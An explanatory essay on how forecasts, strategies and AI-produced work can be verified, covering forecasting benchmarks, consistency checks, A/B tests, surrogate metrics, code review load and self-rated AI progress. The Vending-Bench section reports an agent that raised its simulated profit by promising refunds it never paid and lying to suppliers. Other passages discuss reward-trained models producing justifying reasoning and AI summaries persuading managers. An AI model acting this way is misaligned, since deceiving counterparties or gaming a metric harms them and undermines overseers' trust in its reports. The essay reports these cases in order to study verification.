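Luck averages out over many decisions, but it takes a lot of them. To distinguish a strategist who is right with probability *p* from someone tossing a coin, a company needs about

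$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent decisions. The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking a coin-tosser for someone better or worse than a coin to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognizing a strategist who really has the stated accuracy.

| Strategist is right | Decisions needed | Years at one decision a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 783 | 196 |
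| 60% of the time | 194 | 48 |
| 70% of the time | 47 | 12 |
| 80% of the time | 20 | 5 |

If an AI model advised 194 companies in the same quarter, the outcomes of their decisions wouldn't be independent. A recession that quarter, for example, would make a cautious model look good at nearly every company. If the correlation between any two outcomes were just 0.05, the 194 decisions would provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. Even then, someone would have to judge whether each decision was right, which is hard to do without seeing the alternative.

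### Breaking a plan into dated predictions

Many of the claims behind a strategy can be checked much sooner than the strategy itself. For instance, the market-entry study could include a forecast of a 70% chance that the main competitor will cut its price below $35 by 31 March, and anyone could look up the price on that date.

The usual way to grade such a prediction is the Brier score:

$$B = (p-y)^2$$

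Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% prediction scores 0.09 if the competitor cuts its price and 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% prediction scores 0.25 either way.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. One who says 90% to sound more decisive averages 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

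Scoring a single prediction still proves little, because good 70% forecasts should be wrong three times in ten. But a plan that produced 20 predictions a quarter would reach 194 in about two and a half years. These would be weaker evidence than 194 independent predictions, since predictions about one market often go wrong together.

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on public questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this fixed 2024 baseline. Good Judgment has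 a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Later results avoid this problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions about the future. In September an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

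These results may not carry over to a company's own questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, for some of its questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore do fairly well on those questions by copying the market, but a company that wants to know whether households will subscribe to an unreleased product has no market to copy.

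### Training on events that have already happened

Brier scores can also serve as training rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. Developers can avoid waiting years for results by using past events and giving the model only information from before each event.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) tested this approach on 293 Metaculus questions and found that training on outcomes, which writing style cannot influence, improved forecasts more than prompting the model repeatedly and taking the median. The trained model, with 32 billion parameters, had a better average Brier score (0.179) than an untrained model about seven times its size (0.211), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others. It later topped a live leaderboard for sports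 forecasts.

The reward is still noisy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for one realized outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says a model may also learn to make extreme forecasts, close to 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early to prevent this.

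When a model is tested on past events, it may also already know the answer. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models asked to pretend not to know something had Brier scores 52% different from those of models that really didn't know it. Metaculus therefore distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that are based only on past questions.

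Business strategy adds another difficulty because many of its forecasts are conditional. "If we enter, will the competitor cut its price?" has an answer only if the company enters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to get gradually better at conditional questions as models become more capable, but thought it was still worse at them than top superforecasters.

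Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies tend to enter markets when demand is already rising, so forecasters may rightly expect higher sales in cases where the company enters, even if entering doesn't cause them. The company needs to know how the same market would develop with and without its entry, and no observable event would show whether that forecast was right.

Somebody also has to choose the predictions. An analyst could fill a plan with safe forecasts about inflation and population and get an excellent Brier score without predicting how many ordinary households will subscribe.

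### Catching contradictions before anything happens

A verifier can catch some bad forecasts before the outcome is known. If a study gives a 70% chance that a competitor will cut its price and a 45% chance that it won't, the probabilities add up to 115% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be off by at least 7.5 percentage points, whatever the true chance is.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed such tests for work that people can't grade directly. They found, for example, that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records could move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. A similar check on a business plan would test whether the estimated chance of reaching 100,000 customers is no higher than the estimated chance of reaching 50,000.

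In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. A trader could sell the study's author two tickets, one paying $1 if the competitor cuts its price and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. At the author's own probabilities, the tickets cost $1.15 together, and the trader pays out $1 whatever happens, making 15 cents. The researchers found that forecasters with fewer such contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the events resolved.

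A company can therefore use consistency to screen forecasters before any results arrive, but consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. The market-entry study could forecast 600,000 customers, enough warehouses to serve them and enough revenue to pay for the warehouses. These forecasts would be consistent but all wrong, because they rest on the same biased survey. Training a model to be consistent would also remove the contradictions that make this check useful, without necessarily improving the forecasts.

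The same approach can compare what an agent forecasts with what it does. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. It reports that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, and that 24% of bets went against the outcome the agent's reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible, since betting against a team with a 60% chance of winning is reasonable if the market prices its chance at 75%.

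### Trying ideas on real customers

When a company can repeat a decision, it can use a randomized experiment to estimate what would have happened under the alternative. For example, it can show a new web page to a randomly chosen half of its visitors and the old page to the rest. The two groups differ only by chance and by the page they saw, so the difference in their purchases is an estimate of the new page's effect.

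The groups often have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in purchases from 5% to 5.5% of visitors, the company needs about 31,000 people in each group. A large website may reach that number in a day, but there are far too few comparable countries to test a decision about entering new countries this way.

Experiments show that people are poor at judging business ideas in advance. At Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse, according to a presentation by Dmitriev (2016). Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites Booking.com's figure that nine ideas in ten fail to improve its measures. Testing can still be worthwhile when few ideas succeed. At Airbnb, 20 of 250 ideas for improving search worked, according to AB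 Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*, and together those 20 raised bookings by 6%, worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

These figures come from companies that had already spent years improving their products, so easy gains were scarce. Some were published by firms that sell testing software. An idea that made no significant difference may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Even so, the teams built these features because they expected them to help, and they were usually wrong, so a model judge that perfectly predicted experts' approval would also be wrong about most of these ideas.

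When good ideas are rare, many apparent successes in A/B tests are false, as with any imperfect verifier. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* puts the false share of apparent successes at 22% for companies where one idea in ten works.

Part of a one-off decision can sometimes be tested. The corrected forecast for the market-entry study assumed that 2% of households without a similar product would subscribe. If the plan needs 120,000 customers to break even, and the estimate for households that already own such a product is right, about 3.3% of households without one would have to subscribe.

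The company could offer the product to 2,000 randomly chosen households that don't have a similar one. If 2% subscribed, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, so a true share of 3.3% would be unlikely. This trial could settle the dispute over whether to expect 96,000 or 150,000 customers, which rereading the study could not. But it wouldn't show how a competitor would respond to a national launch, or how long the subscribers would stay.

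### Estimating long-term effects from early signs

A company that wants to know how a decision will affect profit over three years usually can't run a three-year experiment. It can instead measure early signs, such as orders and complaints in the first month, and use them to estimate later profit. Statisticians call such early measures surrogates.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several surrogates using two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received a change and the early results. The other is a set of older records with early and long-term results for other people. The method has three steps:

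1. Use the older records to learn how well each combination of early results predicts the long-term result.
2. Use this relationship to predict a long-term result for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people who didn't receive the change from the average for those who did.

In the simplest case, this reduces to

$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change's effect on early measure *j* and $\beta_j$ is how much that measure adds to the predicted long-term result. Suppose each extra order in the first month predicts $40 more profit over three years, and each complaint predicts $25 less. If a new delivery option adds 0.3 orders and 0.2 complaints per customer, the estimated gain is $12 minus $5, or $7 per customer.

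The method needs a fair experiment and older records of comparable people. Its most doubtful requirement is that the change affects the long-term result only through the measured surrogates. If the extra orders came from a discount, customers might leave when it ended, and the $40 would be far too high. Smaller school classes might raise pupils' later earnings through skills that tests don't measure. The company can't test this assumption with the two datasets alone, because neither records both who received the change and what happened to them years later.

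Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and estimated them using data from three others. Their estimates, based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, came close to the real long-term effects. But the other locations had run similar programmes, so this is weaker evidence that the method would work for an unfamiliar market.

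Early measures have also generally worked well for technology companies. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of experts from 15 online platforms, who largely agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In one analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Two months is still short for a strategy, though. In an advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months.

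The effects of a product change sometimes reverse over time, so a company that relies on early results can make its product worse. Facebook stopped applying some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, when it ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Surrogates can also stop working once people start to aim for them. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that finds a link between activity after seven days and activity after sixty, then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day. This raises the early measure without giving anyone a reason to stay. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even though few companies run many of them.

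### More code, fewer releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of AI programming tools, shows how badly a plausible early measure can mislead. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

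| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, relative to 1.0 without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A manager who assumed that releases would rise in step with commits would have forecast six times the actual increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to human work, such as review, that didn't speed up as much as coding. A hundred commits made with AI therefore lead to fewer releases than a hundred made without it, which violates the assumption behind using commits as a surrogate for releases.

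Releases aren't the final goal either. The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and it leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. The 30% figure also includes no effect from agents working alone, because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Despite these limits, the study gives a company judging an AI strategy good reason to measure releases and use as well as code.

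### Simulated shops and markets

A simulation can let an agent make the same decision hundreds of times in a day. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and its score is the money it makes. In the first published results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average. Its results varied widely, and every model failed in some runs, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule.

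A year later, in a harder version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs reported that the agent had promised refunds it didn't pay and lied to suppliers. The bank balance is an exact verifier of simulated profit, but money from broken promises raises it just as much as money from good decisions. In a real business, customers would complain, and some might sue.

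In 2025, Anthropic had AI models run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The first, Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though people could still persuade them to make bad deals. The shop was small and its customers were unusually playful, but they found weaknesses that the designer of a simulation might not have thought to include.

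A simulation can also show what would have happened if a different decision had been made. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to study whether AI can make causal forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect directly. This could show whether a model confuses what causes growth with what merely accompanies it. It is unclear how well skill in the game would carry over to the real world.

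For the market-entry study, a simulation could test whether the company would run out of cash if sales grew slowly. It couldn't establish how many households would subscribe, because its designer has to supply that number. Running the simulation a thousand times would make the answer more precise, but wouldn't correct an error in that number.

### Repeatable, forecastable and one-off decisions

Experiments work well for checking decisions that a company can repeat, such as those about prices, web pages, advertisements and delivery options, because these affect many customers separately. They are reliable verifiers here because the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. An AI system can also learn from the results, provided somebody runs some of the experiments long enough to catch effects that reverse.

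A company can break some decisions into parts and forecast each one. Whether to build a factory, for example, might depend on energy prices, a permit and a competitor's plans, each of which will become known by a certain date. Dated predictions can show within a year or two whether a forecaster deserves trust on such questions. If early predictions fail, the company also has a reason to stop. But the predictions can't show whether the company chose the right questions or gave each answer the right weight.

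A one-off decision, such as a merger or abandoning a core product, may have no close precedent, and its effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens over the following years. Consistency checks can catch contradictions in the recommendation, and reviewers can examine the methods behind it, but many companies skip even that review. In a survey of 154 U.S. market-research professionals by the firm Knit, 92% said that people outside their departments produced and acted on AI research with no check of its methods, according to an opinion piece in Observer. Both Knit and the respondents have a stake in this problem, Knit commercially and the respondents professionally.

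A company can sometimes make a one-off decision in stages. It could enter the new market in one city, write down in advance what share of subscribers must remain after six months, and expand only if enough do. Part of the decision then becomes an experiment, and part becomes a prediction that can be checked on a set date. But the trial also gives competitors six months to prepare. The company must still decide whether the information is worth that delay, and it can make that decision only once.

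## Whether checking comes back to human judgment

A company that tries a new market in one city can have software count how many subscribers remain after six months. But somebody first had to decide that remaining subscribers were the thing to count, and how many would be enough. People who say that checking always comes back to human judgment often have such decisions in mind, but the statement can mean at least three things:

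1. A person has to judge each result.
2. People have to set the standard, and correct it when it proves wrong.
3. The verifier needs judgment like a person's, whether or not it is a person.

The trial in one city supports the claim about standards. It counts against the other two claims, because the result is determined by software that counts subscribers, which requires no judgment.

### Human review when output doubles

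Not every result needs a person to judge it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, and nobody could have read its 17 million lines in that time. But tests for ordinary software miss so much that many companies still want a colleague to review each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked human review at one software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. With strict controls for company-wide changes, the paper estimates that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

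The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The records don't show whether those who approved without comment read carefully and found nothing wrong or barely looked.

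The drop in human review did no visible harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues are more cautious, because these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Their caution is sensible, since poor code quality was a main reason maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed the tests, and messy code can stay in use for years before it causes problems.

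Other evidence also shows a decline in human review, though a smaller one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

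Reviewers don't always focus on the riskiest changes either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects. Most closed without an explicit review, and those from people who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Why AI reviewers don't remove the load

An AI reviewer's comments give developers more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether such comments were valid. The survey doesn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. But it can't show that AI review fails either, because developers with too much to review may be more likely to adopt it.

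AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found no extra rounds for the AI-written ones, but they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

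Code review demands close attention, but a reviewer who finds one serious fault in fifty changes gets little reward for reading the other forty-nine carefully. He and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research on automation that people who can't keep up with a system they supervise start to rely on it too much. The doubling of silent approvals fits that warning, though it doesn't prove that reviewers had stopped reading.

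People also step in while an agent is still working. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish tasks that needed one short correction from tasks that somebody rescued repeatedly. Either way, a reviewer who checks only the finished work can't tell how much of its quality came from the person who intervened.

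### Reports that take minutes to write

Outsiders can overload reviewers more easily than colleagues can. Google pays outside researchers who find security flaws in its open-source software. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through this bug bounty because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026). Markovic reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) that the volume had overwhelmed reviewers. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The open-source project curl had already closed its own bounty after receiving submissions that included seven AI-generated ones in sixteen hours.

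Suppose one report in twenty is valid and an engineer needs twenty minutes to reject each of the others. The engineer then spends more than six hours rejecting invalid reports for every real flaw found. If AI doubles the number of reports without finding any more real flaws, that rises to thirteen hours. The program may then no longer be worth running, even though engineers check each report as well and as quickly as before.

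Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes a better remedy than hiring more engineers. Google now favours short reports that contain only a reproducer (a program or set of steps that triggers the bug) and whatever else is needed to confirm the bug. Software can run many of these reproducers and discard the reports whose reproducers fail, so people need to read only the rest. The submitter has to do more work, and a long, confident explanation no longer helps a false report.

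People still have to decide how serious a confirmed flaw is. Many business claims can't come with a reproducer, so a company has to either pay somebody to judge them or act on them unchecked.

### What an expert's verdict costs

Catalini and colleagues propose a formula for the cost of having an expert verify a task:

$$c_H = w(S)\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here *S* is the expert's experience, *w*(*S*) is the wage for that experience, and *t* is the time until the true result appears. For the same expert, a strategy whose result appears after three years costs about 156 times as much to verify as an advertisement whose result appears after a week, even if reading either proposal takes one afternoon. This is because the cost includes responsibility for any mistake not yet discovered.

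Using more experienced experts lowers the cost of verification only if their wages don't rise faster than their experience. An expert with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes verification 50% more expensive. Catalini and colleagues conclude that most work whose results take years to appear, including corporate strategy, is economically unverifiable. Companies will check such work only if mistakes are expensive enough to the company itself.

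The formula assumes that costs rise in proportion to the delay, which nobody has measured. It makes most sense when an expert guarantees the result. A company that only wants to know whether a study has an obvious flaw can pay an expert for an afternoon's work. Under the formula, dated predictions and small trials are valuable because they shorten *t* for part of a decision.

Catalini and colleagues also expect good human checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, which companies now give to AI. Senior experts' verdicts become training data that helps AI do more of the experts' work. Companies may then use AI to check AI, which is cheap, but the checker may miss the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. The amount of work that counts as verified could stay the same while more of it is wrong.

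In Knit's survey of market-research professionals, 90% said they spent about seven hours a week correcting AI output before senior leaders saw it, according to Observer, though people tend to estimate their own hours poorly. Observer also cites a 2026 survey by the insurer Nationwide in which only 25% of small and mid-sized business owners had a procedure for verifying AI-generated information before using it in decisions.

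Companies may need a person to take responsibility for work even when they don't need one to check it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect advice its chatbot had given a customer about fares. Requiring a named manager to approve each study can make it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't make the approval accurate.

### Where the standard comes from

The claim that people have to set the standard is much stronger. Two programmers given the same description of an invoice program will write different tests. One may test what happens when a customer pays twice, while the other tests how quickly the program handles a thousand invoices. Both sets run automatically, but each depends on somebody's view of what could go wrong and what matters.

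Other verifiers depend on people in the same way. Experts chose the weights in PaperBench's rubrics, and annotators supplied the labels used to measure SAURON's accuracy. A proof checker can confirm that a program satisfies a theorem, but not that the theorem covers everything the program's users need. A model that translates users' wishes into formal language has to guess wherever those wishes are vague.

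People can't avoid relying on human judgment by writing down everything they want at the start, because, as *The Verification Horizon* argues, some omissions are noticed only when a result disappoints someone.

The best reply is that people don't have to repeat these decisions for every result, because they can use one rubric or test suite for thousands of attempts. Models can also write the detailed criteria from a specification, as the Qwen team's evaluator does.

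Many standards inside a long project don't come directly from people either. An agent that needs the number of households in a country for a forecast can decide that a recent census is good enough, because the forecast's purpose determines how accurate the number must be. The agent derives hundreds of smaller aims from the main aim the company sets, which leaves much less for people to do. But a mistake in deriving a smaller aim can be as damaging as a mistake in the work itself.

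The human judgment needed per result can therefore become very small, but it doesn't disappear. How often people have to step in again depends on how stable the standard is. The rules of logic hardly change, but the tests for a programming language need revision when a new version comes out. A company that commissions studies of unfamiliar markets may discover a new requirement with each study.

AI can also make corrections easier by finding early on where the result would disappoint. Before building the invoice program, an agent could notice that the specification doesn't cover payments for several invoices. It could ask the manager whether to allow them and show what would happen under each answer. The manager could answer in seconds, but would still have to decide what the company wants.

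### Learning the standard from users

Users often grade an AI system's work without meaning to, by correcting it. The Qwen team used its senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant to label the assistant's work as approved, rejected or neutral. The labelling model had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when unsure.

The team then compared three ways to train a model on the same conversations:

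- Imitate all the assistant's work equally.
- Imitate approved work slightly more and rejected work slightly less.
- Make approved stretches of work more likely and rejected stretches less likely, compared with the model before training, and imitate the neutral ones. The team calls this method Span-KTO.

On Aone-bench, a private software engineering benchmark, the model solved 14.8% of tasks after plain imitation and 28.1% after Span-KTO. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. Both versions learned from the same conversations, so the gains reflect the feedback rather than extra examples. Outsiders can't examine Aone-bench, and its tasks may resemble the engineers' own work, so the smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified is a safer guide to what other developers could expect.

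A model trained with rejected work discarded altogether averaged 37.2% on three versions of SWE-bench, compared with 41.8% for plain imitation. An engineer may reject an hour of work because of its last step, even though the earlier steps can still be worth learning from. A user's rejection is often good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't reliably show which step was at fault.

The experiment supports the claim about standards and weakens the claim that a person must review each result. Engineers supplied the standard through their ordinary replies, and a model applied it to stretches of work without anyone filling in a grading form. Other verifiers, mostly software tests, still made the final check of success.

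Users can judge only what they notice. A program that stores passwords without protection will seem fine until somebody steals them. Users also cannot easily tell when a better solution existed. A model trained only on users' reactions would learn to avoid visible faults much faster than hidden ones, so developers still need tests, security reviews and later evidence of how the work turned out.

### Whether a verifier must judge as people do

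Some verifiers work without human-like judgment, such as Lean's kernel or an experiment that counts purchases. The claim that a verifier needs such judgment is more plausible for open-ended work, but it combines two abilities that a verifier can have separately.

A verifier may need to predict what people will like. *The Verification Horizon* tested this with model judges that graded web pages against a rubric, on 671 tasks attempted by eight models. The judges' ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But the judges agreed with people on only 34–41% of comparisons between two pages. Agreement this low probably means ties counted against the judges in many cases, but it is still far below what a company would want when deciding whether to accept a single page.

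Both results can be true because errors on individual pages partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. The judge whose ranking of the models was closer to the human ranking agreed with people less often on individual pages. A verifier can therefore match people's preferences well enough to compare two models and still be a poor substitute for a customer's own judgment of a single website.

A verifier may also need knowledge of the subject. Noticing that the market-entry study surveyed the wrong households requires knowing how samples can mislead and connecting a line in the appendix with a forecast elsewhere in the study. This takes broad knowledge but no human tastes, and a model doesn't have to reach the conclusion the way a person would. Models have already found more planted errors in clinical trials than human reviewers did.

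Imitating people too closely can be a disadvantage for a verifier, for example when predicting which product changes will help. Open-ended work needs a verifier that understands the work well enough to notice a fault nobody listed, and knows the client well enough to tell whether the fault matters. Many people lack that understanding, that knowledge, or both for a given project.

### When the generator is more persuasive than its judge

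Human judges are also open to persuasion, a weakness that proof checkers lack. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Convincing an engineer that broken code works is different from changing somebody's opinion or getting a donation, because the engineer can run the code. A reviewer who knows the subject may also be harder to sway. But a manager who reads an agent's summary of its own market study has much less protection against being misled, especially if checking the evidence would take a week. Training that rewards approval could make such summaries even more persuasive.

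A company can reduce this risk by changing what the judge sees. It can give a reviewer the data and the question without the agent's conclusion, then compare the two answers. It can also require evidence that somebody can run or look up, as Google does with reproducers. Debate adds a second persuasive model to argue the other side, which helps most when the dispute ends in something the judge can check.

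Replacing the manager with a model judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A model may give less weight to a confident tone, or it may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. The company can test whether wording affects the score by giving the judge several versions of the same study that differ only in wording.

### Models that rate their own developer's progress

The risk of a biased judge is greatest when its builder has a stake in the result. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

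Suppose a share *p* of the work is really led by Claude. If the rater recognises a share *s* of that work and wrongly gives Claude credit for a share *f* of the rest, the reported figure is

$$\text{reported share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A rater that recognised all of Claude's work and wrongly credited Claude with 13% of the rest would report a share of 26% when the true share was 15%. But that rater would also have reported at least 13% in February, when the reported share was below 1%. A constant bias toward Claude therefore can't explain the rise.

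A change in the rater could explain some of the rise, for example if a newer and more generous model rated the August work. The records may have changed too. Agents that write longer plans and more confident reports could look more like leaders, even if people still made the important decisions. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but the ratings alone can't show how much.

Outside calibration would need people from outside Anthropic with access to the full records of who proposed an idea, who changed it and who decided to continue. They would choose projects at random from both months and rate them without seeing the model's ratings or, as far as possible, the dates. If they rated 400 pieces of work from August, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about four percentage points. Anthropic could then have one fixed model rate the work from both months, and the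 outsiders could measure its errors in each.

Several people should rate each piece of work independently. If they often disagreed about what "led" means, the company would need a clearer definition before anyone could calibrate a model. A different company's model would be a cheaper rater and would remove one conflict of interest, but it could make the same errors, and detecting them would require some human ratings or another independent measure.

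OpenAI's claims about its own progress need similar checks. In September OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) also noted that the metrics were the company's own. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive.

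Some evidence of progress doesn't depend on ratings. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, as their use of its coding agent also increased. But they also had much more computing power, as eWeek points out, so the agent may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving similar projects the same computing power and randomly choosing which teams may use agents. Nobody would have to rate who led the work, but the company would still have to choose what to compare. A simple count of experiments would favour teams whose agents ran many unimportant ones.
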